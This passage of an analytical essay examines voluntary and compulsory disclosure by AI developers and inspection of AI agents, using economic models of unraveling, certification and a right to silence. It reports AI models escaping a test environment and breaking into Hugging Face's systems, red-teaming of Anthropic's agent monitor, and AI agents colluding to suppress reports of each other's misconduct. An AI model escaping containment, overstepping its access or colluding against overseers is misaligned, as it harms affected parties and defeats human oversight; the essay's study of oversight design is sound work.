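The record of voluntary disclosure is longer for the companies that develop AI models. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored major developers on 100 indicators, such as what they disclose about the data, labour and computing power behind a model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and Meta's from 60 to 31.

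Some of the drop in scores comes from changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several harder to satisfy and scored some companies for the first time. Even so, steady pressure on silent companies should have pushed scores up. Stanford HAI attributes the differences between companies to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

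Direct requests have worked better than general market pressure. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 14 companies prepared reports for the 2024 edition when the researchers asked them to, and the reports included new information. A company that ignores such a request gets a low score next to its name, a more visible penalty than suspicion from customers who may never have noticed the missing information.

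Safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, also began as voluntary documents. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

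If clearer commitments brought in customers, some company would probably have copied them. Instead, each company published a document, so none was conspicuously silent, but filled it with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, and argue that public grading can improve behaviour where a company's reputation affects hiring or its relations with regulators.

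Readers can't punish an omission that they don't notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026, Oxford Internet Institute) compared successive versions of the frameworks to test whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. For 64% of material changes, the reader would not learn that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account didn't mention even the general kind of commitment. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left out 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

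From these figures, roughly 80% of the changes that developers did not clearly announce were weakenings, compared with 65% of the announced ones. Silence is therefore somewhat bad news, but a reader has to find the change first, so the premise that observers know the evidence exists fails here. Developers also replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label. An AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu adjudicated part of it, but no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

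Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each revision of its main framework since version 2.2. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. If readers punished silence as the theory predicts, xAI should have suffered for its silence and other developers should have started publishing comparisons like Anthropic's, but Zhu found none that do.

Companies may even expect more trouble from disclosing than from keeping quiet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that admits its internal models work with little human oversight could attract public criticism or regulators' attention. A rival that has the same practices but says nothing avoids both, unless observers assume the worst about it.

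### Letting evaluators inside

In 2026, two developers went further and let outsiders inspect their internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes these first two cases. In March, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

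The investigators had only limited access on their second visit. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

What followed looked a little like unraveling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Both commitments soon had results:

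- Anthropic (October 2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have weaker rights to publish.
- OpenAI (November 2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

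A redaction is a partial refusal to disclose, and readers can't tell whether the missing passage protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Readers then wouldn't have to guess, because the evaluator would have seen both the evidence and the reason for hiding it. Delays are harder to handle this way, because the public may not know that a report exists.

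A serious incident had just occurred and lawmakers were paying attention, so the companies had reasons to act besides competition. The fact that one company made its offer first therefore doesn't establish that competition was the cause. Charnock and colleagues don't report that any developer lost customers by keeping evaluators out. At most, the sequence shows that once a leading rival has let evaluators in, a company finds it harder to explain why it hasn't.

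### Where the law has replaced the choice

Some disclosures by AI developers are now mandatory. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe three US state laws that apply to the largest developers.

| Law | Main duties to disclose or be inspected | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
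| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Submit to an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

California's law requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, and to justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each new version of their framework to the EU's AI Office.

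Once the law requires developers to publish a framework, readers can learn almost nothing about a developer from the fact that it has one, since careful and careless companies both have to publish. Steps that go beyond the law are more informative. For example, none of the three state laws requires a developer to host METR's staff in its offices, so Anthropic's decision to do so still distinguishes it from companies that only meet their legal duties. Submitting to an audit will become less informative in Illinois from 2028, when the law will require it.

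Disclosure laws also compel only the disclosures they specify. Zhu notes that both California and the EU require developers to explain why a framework changed, but neither requires them to list each change. A company can therefore comply by giving a general justification that leaves out the commitments it weakened. Anthropic keeps an itemised changelog for a separate compliance document, in language that closely follows the California law. But it has withdrawn the document's earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

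The fines are small for the companies that face them. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. New York can also fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation, and its rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. For these developers, the largest first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so one with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to stay silent and pay.

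## Who gains and who loses from the pressure to open

In the registry of agents with reliability 1 to 5, clients pay every agent 3 if all of them stay silent. After unraveling, they pay 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best two agents gain 2 and 1, the worst two lose 2 and 1, and the total is still 15. Disclosure never changes the total when clients pay each agent what they believe it is worth, because their beliefs are right on average either way. Opening therefore only moves money from worse agents to better ones, so any cost of opening is a loss to agents as a group.

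### What agents lose together

In the fixed-cost example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, opening costs 0.1, and every agent with quality above 0.2 opens. Four fifths of agents pay the cost, so agents lose 0.08 on average. The table compares this outcome with one in which no agent can open and each earns 0.5.

| Quality | Share of agents | What they do | Average earnings after the cost | Change |
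|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20% | Stay silent | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40% | Open | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | Open | 0.7 | +0.2 |

Agents in the middle group open, but they would prefer that no agent could. An agent of quality 0.5 keeps 0.4 if it opens and would earn only 0.1 if it alone stayed silent.

Lowering the cost of inspection can increase the total loss, because more agents then open. When the cost is c, a share 1 − 2c of agents open, so the average loss is c(1 − 2c). Cutting the cost from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the average loss from 0.08 to 0.12. The average loss peaks at 0.125 when c is 0.25. Below that cost, it falls as c falls, and nears zero only as c approaches zero.

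Opening an agent to inspection can hurt an owner who dislikes risk, even when it costs nothing. Ali and colleagues give an example in which the informed party always ends up revealing everything, although on average it would do best if the other side learned nothing. Suppose an owner doesn't yet know its agent's quality and values earnings at their square root. Without disclosure it earns a certain 0.5, which is worth 0.71 to it, while with disclosure it could earn anything from 0 to 1, which is worth 0.67 on average. The owner would give up about 0.056 of its earnings to make disclosure impossible.

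### When better decisions are worth the cost

These losses can be worth bearing if clients act differently because of what they learn. Suppose 100 clients have one job each, and the value of a correct result ranges evenly across clients from $0 to $100. There are 40 agents, and half always get the job right while the other half never do. If no agents open, the 40 clients with the most at stake hire them at $30 each, and the results are worth $1,600 in total. If the good agents prove they are good, the 20 clients with the most at stake hire them at $80 each, and the results are worth $1,800.

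The extra $200 justifies the inspections only if they cost the 20 good agents less than $10 each. But a good agent that proved itself while the others were silent could raise its fee from $30 to about $80, so it would open at any cost up to about $50. If opening costs $30, all the good agents open and each ends up $20 better off. The useless agents lose $600 in total, and clients lose $200 because good agents now charge more, so the market as a whole is $400 worse off.

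This example simplifies a model from Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019), *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*, in which good products cost more to make. They prove that free and accurate information always raises the total value in such a market, and show that costly or inaccurate certification can lower it. When some good sellers get certificates, the average quality of uncertified goods falls, and their price may no longer cover a good seller's costs, so good sellers without a certificate leave. Creane and colleagues attribute most of the harm to such effects on the market, rather than to the money spent on certificates.

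Agents may open too little when opening would prevent a conflict. In the war example, a strong country weighs what it would give up by opening only against its own share of the 0.2 that peace saves, and ignores what its opponent would gain. But when strong countries are so common that the proposer already offers everyone 0.6, there is no war to prevent, and proof would only let the proposer offer weak countries 0.4 less.

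Opening can also encourage developers to build better agents. Suppose a developer could raise its agent's quality by 0.2 at a cost of 0.05. If clients can't tell the difference, the developer pays 0.05 and earns nothing extra. Asseyer and Weksler (2022), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, mention such investment as a reason informing a market may benefit society. In their own model, however, the same sales happen with or without certificates, so the money spent on certification is wasted.

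Inspection is therefore worth most to the planner with the contract to review if the planner would respond to finding a weak summariser by giving it easier work or hiring another agent. If the planner would give the same job to the same agent whatever the inspection found, the inspection could change only the fee.

### Honest agents without proof, and agents that bargain

An honest agent that can't prove its quality may lose more than a poor one. When 90% of agents have evidence of their quality, clients value any agent that shows none at 0.24. The 10% that have no evidence are worth 0.5 on average, so they are underpaid by an average of 0.26. Another 22% of all agents are poor ones that hide their evidence, and they are overpaid by an average of 0.12. The total underpayment equals the total overpayment, so the money that agents without evidence lose goes to those hiding it.

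As evidence becomes more common, fewer agents bear this burden, but it is heavier for each of them. When 99% of agents have evidence, an agent without it loses 0.41 on average. An excellent agent could lose almost everything it is worth if its owner rents the model and can't show the weights.

Agents that bargain face a different loss. In the earlier example, when every purchasing agent opened its instructions, the combined gain of buyers and seller rose by 1/8. The seller took all of that increase, along with everything the buyers had gained before.

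### The test designer's share

Whoever controls the test can capture much of the value of inspection. Asseyer and Weksler study a single profit-seeking certifier whose customers don't know the quality of what they sell until they buy the test.

Suppose an agent's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its owner can hire it out to clients or use it in-house, where it is worth 80% as much. An untested agent is then worth 0.5 to clients and 0.4 to its owner on average, so hiring it out creates a gain of 0.1. If the certifier offers an exact test, it earns the most by charging 0.18, and about 56% of owners buy the test at that fee. Owners with results above 0.4 disclose them. Those with lower results hire out their agents uncertified for 0.4, as do owners who don't buy the test. The certifier earns an average of 0.1 per owner, which is the entire gain from hiring out, so owners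 and clients are no better off than if the agents had stayed in-house.

The certifier could also earn 0.1 per owner by testing everyone for a fee of 0.1, but it would have to run almost twice as many tests. It therefore prefers to leave some agents uncertified, and poor ones can go unnoticed among them.

A regulator that wanted clients to know more could require a less precise test. Suppose the test reports exact quality only above 0.8 and otherwise reports "below 0.8". Agents below 0.8 average 0.4, so an owner with a bad result still gets as much as it could expect from keeping an untested agent in-house. The certifier now does best by charging 0.1 and testing everyone. The average squared error in clients' beliefs falls from 0.053 to 0.043 because more agents take part, as with Harbaugh and Rasmusen's coarse grades.

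### Outsiders and collusion

People who never deal with an agent can still benefit when it is inspectable. Residents of a disputed territory take no part in the bargaining but suffer if there is a war, and their losses are in addition to the 0.2 that the two countries save by avoiding it. A company that relies on a contract review also benefits if the planner has checked its summariser.

However, agents that can trust each other can cooperate against everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with safety arrangements in which AI agents monitor or argue against one another. Suppose two agents each have a reason to report the other's misconduct. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, reporting is defection, so agents that can't read each other both report and get 1 each. If they can read each other, they can both run DupocBot, stay quiet and get 3 each. Each agent gains 2, and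 their overseer loses the reports it relied on.

AI agents may be able to collude without being transparent to each other. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports on the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, a sacrifice that ordinary game theory doesn't predict. Duclaux and colleagues still found that more transparency led to more cooperation in their simulations, and they suggest that designers should control what agents can learn about each other.

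Designers could do this by making agents open to overseers but not to one another. An auditor might read an agent's code and publish only that it passed a reliability test, which would reveal little about whether the agent would keep quiet for an accomplice. But a certificate stating that the agent cooperates with any agent that cooperates with it would give an accomplice the assurance it needs, even if the code stayed secret.

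Keeping all agents unreadable to each other would also prevent the agreements that stop them from fighting. It is probably better to let agents read each other where they might otherwise come into conflict, and to prevent them from doing so where one is supposed to check the other.

### Voluntary only in form?

Half of the agents that open in the fixed-cost example end up worse off than if nobody could open. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argues that people are heading for the same problem. One of his examples is a US car insurer that offered discounts of up to 25% to drivers who let it monitor their driving. Careful drivers accept to get the discount. Once enough of them have accepted, the insurer can assume that the remaining drivers drive badly, and those drivers have to accept monitoring too or pay more.

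Privacy law usually tries to protect people by giving them control over their information. Peppet thinks this fails here because people who can unlock their own records can face pressure to do so: "that control is itself the undoing of their privacy". An executive of a company installing iris scanners in the Mexican city of León made a similar point, predicting that everyone would opt in because opting out would attract attention.

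The argument applies to only some of those who disclose. In the fixed-cost example, the other half of the agents that open are better off and would object to being stopped. Peppet expects people to divide the same way, with those who have good records opposing limits on disclosure.

The pressure to disclose is also often weaker in practice than in theory. Peppet discusses a study of about 3,000 applicants to US colleges where reporting scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, was optional. Applicants with the highest scores reported them, but women and African Americans were more likely to withhold reasonably good ones. The study's suggested explanation is that many in these groups regard the test as unfair. Peppet expects such norms against disclosure to give way when information is valuable and easy to verify.

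He also expects the pressure to fall more on consumers than on companies. Insurers and employers know how to interpret silence, while many consumers don't, so companies can make consumers disclose more easily than the reverse. The evidence on salad dressings and AI developers fits this prediction. If it also holds for AI agents, a consumer's purchasing agent will have to open itself to inspection by a large retailer more often than the retailer's agent will have to open itself to the consumer's agent.

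Even strong pressure to open isn't always unfair. The economist George Stigler, whom Peppet quotes, pointed out that hiding differences between people redistributes income among them. An unreliable summariser that earns the average fee takes money from reliable ones, so it has a weak complaint when clients find out. Honest agents without proof have a much stronger complaint, as do agents that would have to reveal a negotiating limit or another client's files to prove something else.

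### How a right to silence could help the innocent

Jeremy Bentham argued that only the guilty want a right to silence, because innocent people are eager to explain themselves. Seidmann and Stein (2000) reply in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* that innocent people can benefit from the right without using it. If juries hold silence against suspects, the guilty will lie instead, and their lies will make true stories less believable.

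In an invented example, 72 of 100 suspects are guilty. The other 28 met the witness innocently, 6 in a bar, 11 in a shop and 11 on a train. The witness never lies but can't tell the crime apart from one of these three kinds of meeting. There is a 40% chance that it is the bar, and a 30% chance each for the shop and the train. Suspects don't know which it is. A jury convicts if it puts the probability of guilt above 90%.

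1. Suppose jurors must ignore silence. A guilty suspect says nothing. If the witness can't rule out the bar, the probability of guilt is 72 out of 78, or 92%, and the jury convicts. If the witness can't rule out the shop or the train, it is 72 out of 83, or 87%, and the jury acquits. The guilty suspect goes free 60% of the time, while the best lie would work only 40% of the time. Since only innocent suspects tell stories, jurors believe every story that fits the witness's report.
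2. Suppose jurors may hold silence against a suspect. Guilty suspects now lie, and in equilibrium three quarters of them claim to have been in the bar. When the witness can't rule that story out, jurors convict a quarter of the people who tell it. Guilty suspects go free 30% of the time, and juries convict 10% of the innocent people who really were in the bar.

The right protects some innocent suspects, but with these numbers it frees 36 more guilty suspects for every innocent one it saves. It helps the innocent only when the evidence is moderately strong. If the evidence is weak, juries acquit innocent suspects anyway, and if it is very strong, guilty suspects confess. Innocent people with a firm alibi don't need the right, because guilty suspects can't imitate them.

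In *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, Bibas (2003) objects that real suspects don't behave like this. In one study he cites, about 12% of suspects stayed silent under questioning, 42% incriminated themselves and 46% denied guilt or said nothing incriminating. He concludes that many guilty suspects lie even though they could stay silent, so juries still can't take innocent people's stories at face value. In *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, Seidmann (2005) developed the model further and found that the best available data were inconsistent with competing models but not with his own.

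For AI agents, the argument depends on how hard the evidence is to fake. If poor agents can't fake what good ones show, pressure to open doesn't produce imitations, but many inspections can be faked to some degree. Suppose there are 50 good agents and 50 poor ones, and an audit that good agents always pass. Poor agents pass half the time if their owners train them for it, which takes some effort, and never pass otherwise. As long as poor agents can find work without the audit, their owners don't bother training them, and every agent that passes is good. Once clients turn away every agent that hasn't passed, the owners train their poor agents and 25 of them get through, so an agent that passes has only a 67% chance of being good.

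An audit can therefore be more informative when agents are allowed to refuse it without penalty. But if only poor agents refuse, clients can infer that an agent that refuses is poor, and they have good reason to hold the refusal against it. Preventing this would take a rule that binds clients the way a judge's instruction to ignore a suspect's silence binds jurors.

### Refusing everyone

Banning a question is the mildest way to protect people who refuse to answer it, and it usually fails. In an example Peppet takes from the economist Robert Frank, employers can't ask job applicants about their family plans, but applicants whose answers would please an employer can still volunteer them. Employers can then draw conclusions about those who say nothing.

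An agent's owner could instead refuse all inspections as a matter of policy, but this works only if the owner refuses even when the results would be favorable. A company that runs many agents is best placed to do this, because its refusal reveals nothing about any one agent and clients can judge only the company as a whole. Suppose that companies' average quality ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 and that opening costs 0.1 per agent. Even the best company would then lose by opening all its agents. But it would also have to avoid opening only its best agents, since clients would then think worse of the others.

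Owners could also agree to stay silent. In the fixed-cost example, the owners of the 60% of agents with quality below 0.6 would vote for such a pact. Owners who don't yet know their agents' quality would all support it, because it saves them 0.08 on average. But the owner of the best agent would gain 0.4 by breaking the pact, so it would need a penalty at least that large.

Sometimes the law penalizes disclosure. US banks, for example, are not allowed to publish the reports of their official examiners. If they could, healthy banks would announce their results, and customers would rush to withdraw their money from banks that didn't. Peppet doubts that such bans could cover personal information generally, because Americans have a constitutional right to talk about themselves.

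A technical solution is to make disclosure impossible. Peppet cites a proposal for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they can't open while they are alive, so that nobody can infer anything from the diaries staying closed. An owner could encrypt its agent's logs with a key that it doesn't hold. It would have to do this before learning how the agent performs, or clients would treat the encryption as a refusal to disclose. Owners whose clients want confidentiality might favour this, while owners with excellent records would lose a way to prove how well their agents perform.

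### Banning the use of what an agent reveals

A ban on use lets people disclose information but forbids the recipient to act on it. For example, the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from acting on genetic test results, so customers have nothing to gain by showing good results and are not penalized for withholding them.

Peppet considers such bans the most promising legal defence against unraveling but notes that they are often hard to pass. Congress debated the genetic law for more than a decade. People with bad results gain the most from a ban, and those who don't yet know their results may want one as insurance. People with good results pay for a ban through higher premiums, and companies that profit from sorting their customers also oppose it. Peppet thinks bans succeed mainly where people already broadly agree that discrimination is wrong, as with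 race, sex and genes.

For AI agents, a ban makes the most sense for facts that would only help the other side get a better price. If sellers couldn't base prices on a buyer's instructions, buyers in the earlier example would keep their average gain of 1/8, but they could no longer gain 1/6 by proving only a range. In Ali and colleagues' insurance model, a ban can likewise prevent customers from benefiting by revealing a little.

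A ban on using reliability would do more harm. In the market with 100 clients, it would lower the value of the results from $1,800 to $1,600, so the ban is worthwhile only if it saves more than $10 per inspection. Good agents would have reason to oppose it. Useless agents would favour it, and clients as a group would also gain, because good agents charge less when they can't prove they are good.

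Bans are also hard to enforce when the forbidden fact can be inferred from another. Peppet describes US colleges that promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid. They can still disadvantage those who do by favouring early applicants, because people who need aid are less likely to apply early. An AI client might likewise infer an agent's quality from its response times, and might have to open its own code to inspection to show that it doesn't.

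### Making inspection compulsory

Compulsory inspection removes the choice, so clients have no refusals to interpret. It adds little where clients already punish silence. In the fixed-cost example, it would force only the worst fifth of agents, those below 0.2, to open. Clients would learn only how these agents differ from one another, and the average cost would rise from 0.08 to 0.1.

The case for compulsory inspection is stronger when clients don't treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose they naively value every silent agent at 0.5. Only agents worth more than 0.6 then open to inspection, and clients overpay the others by 0.2 on average. Compulsory inspection would save clients 0.12 per agent in the market, at an extra cost of 0.06. These clients would therefore gain from a mandate, at the expense of the agents they now overpay.

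Outsiders have an even better reason to want an inspection. An agent might harm them even if they never hire it, and they can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere. If an inspection could reveal a dangerous ability, the benefit to outsiders might justify it even when clients and owners would rather not pay for it.

A disclosure mandate could help or hurt honest agents that have no proof of their honesty. If it required evidence they can't produce, it would shut them out of the market. A mandate that came with a test any agent could take would help them, because clients would no longer confuse them with agents that have something to hide. The test must be hard to fake, though, since a mandate gives the owner of every low-quality agent a reason to train it to pass.

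Auditors would welcome a mandate where few owners now ask for audits. But the certifier in Asseyer and Weksler's model would not, because it already takes the whole gain from hiring and would have to carry out more tests for the same revenue.

Mandates also let lawmakers choose who inspects an agent. Under market pressure, an agent may have to show its program to any counterpart that demands it, including one that wants to collude. A law could require the agent to show its program to an auditor but forbid it to show the program to the agents it is supposed to check.
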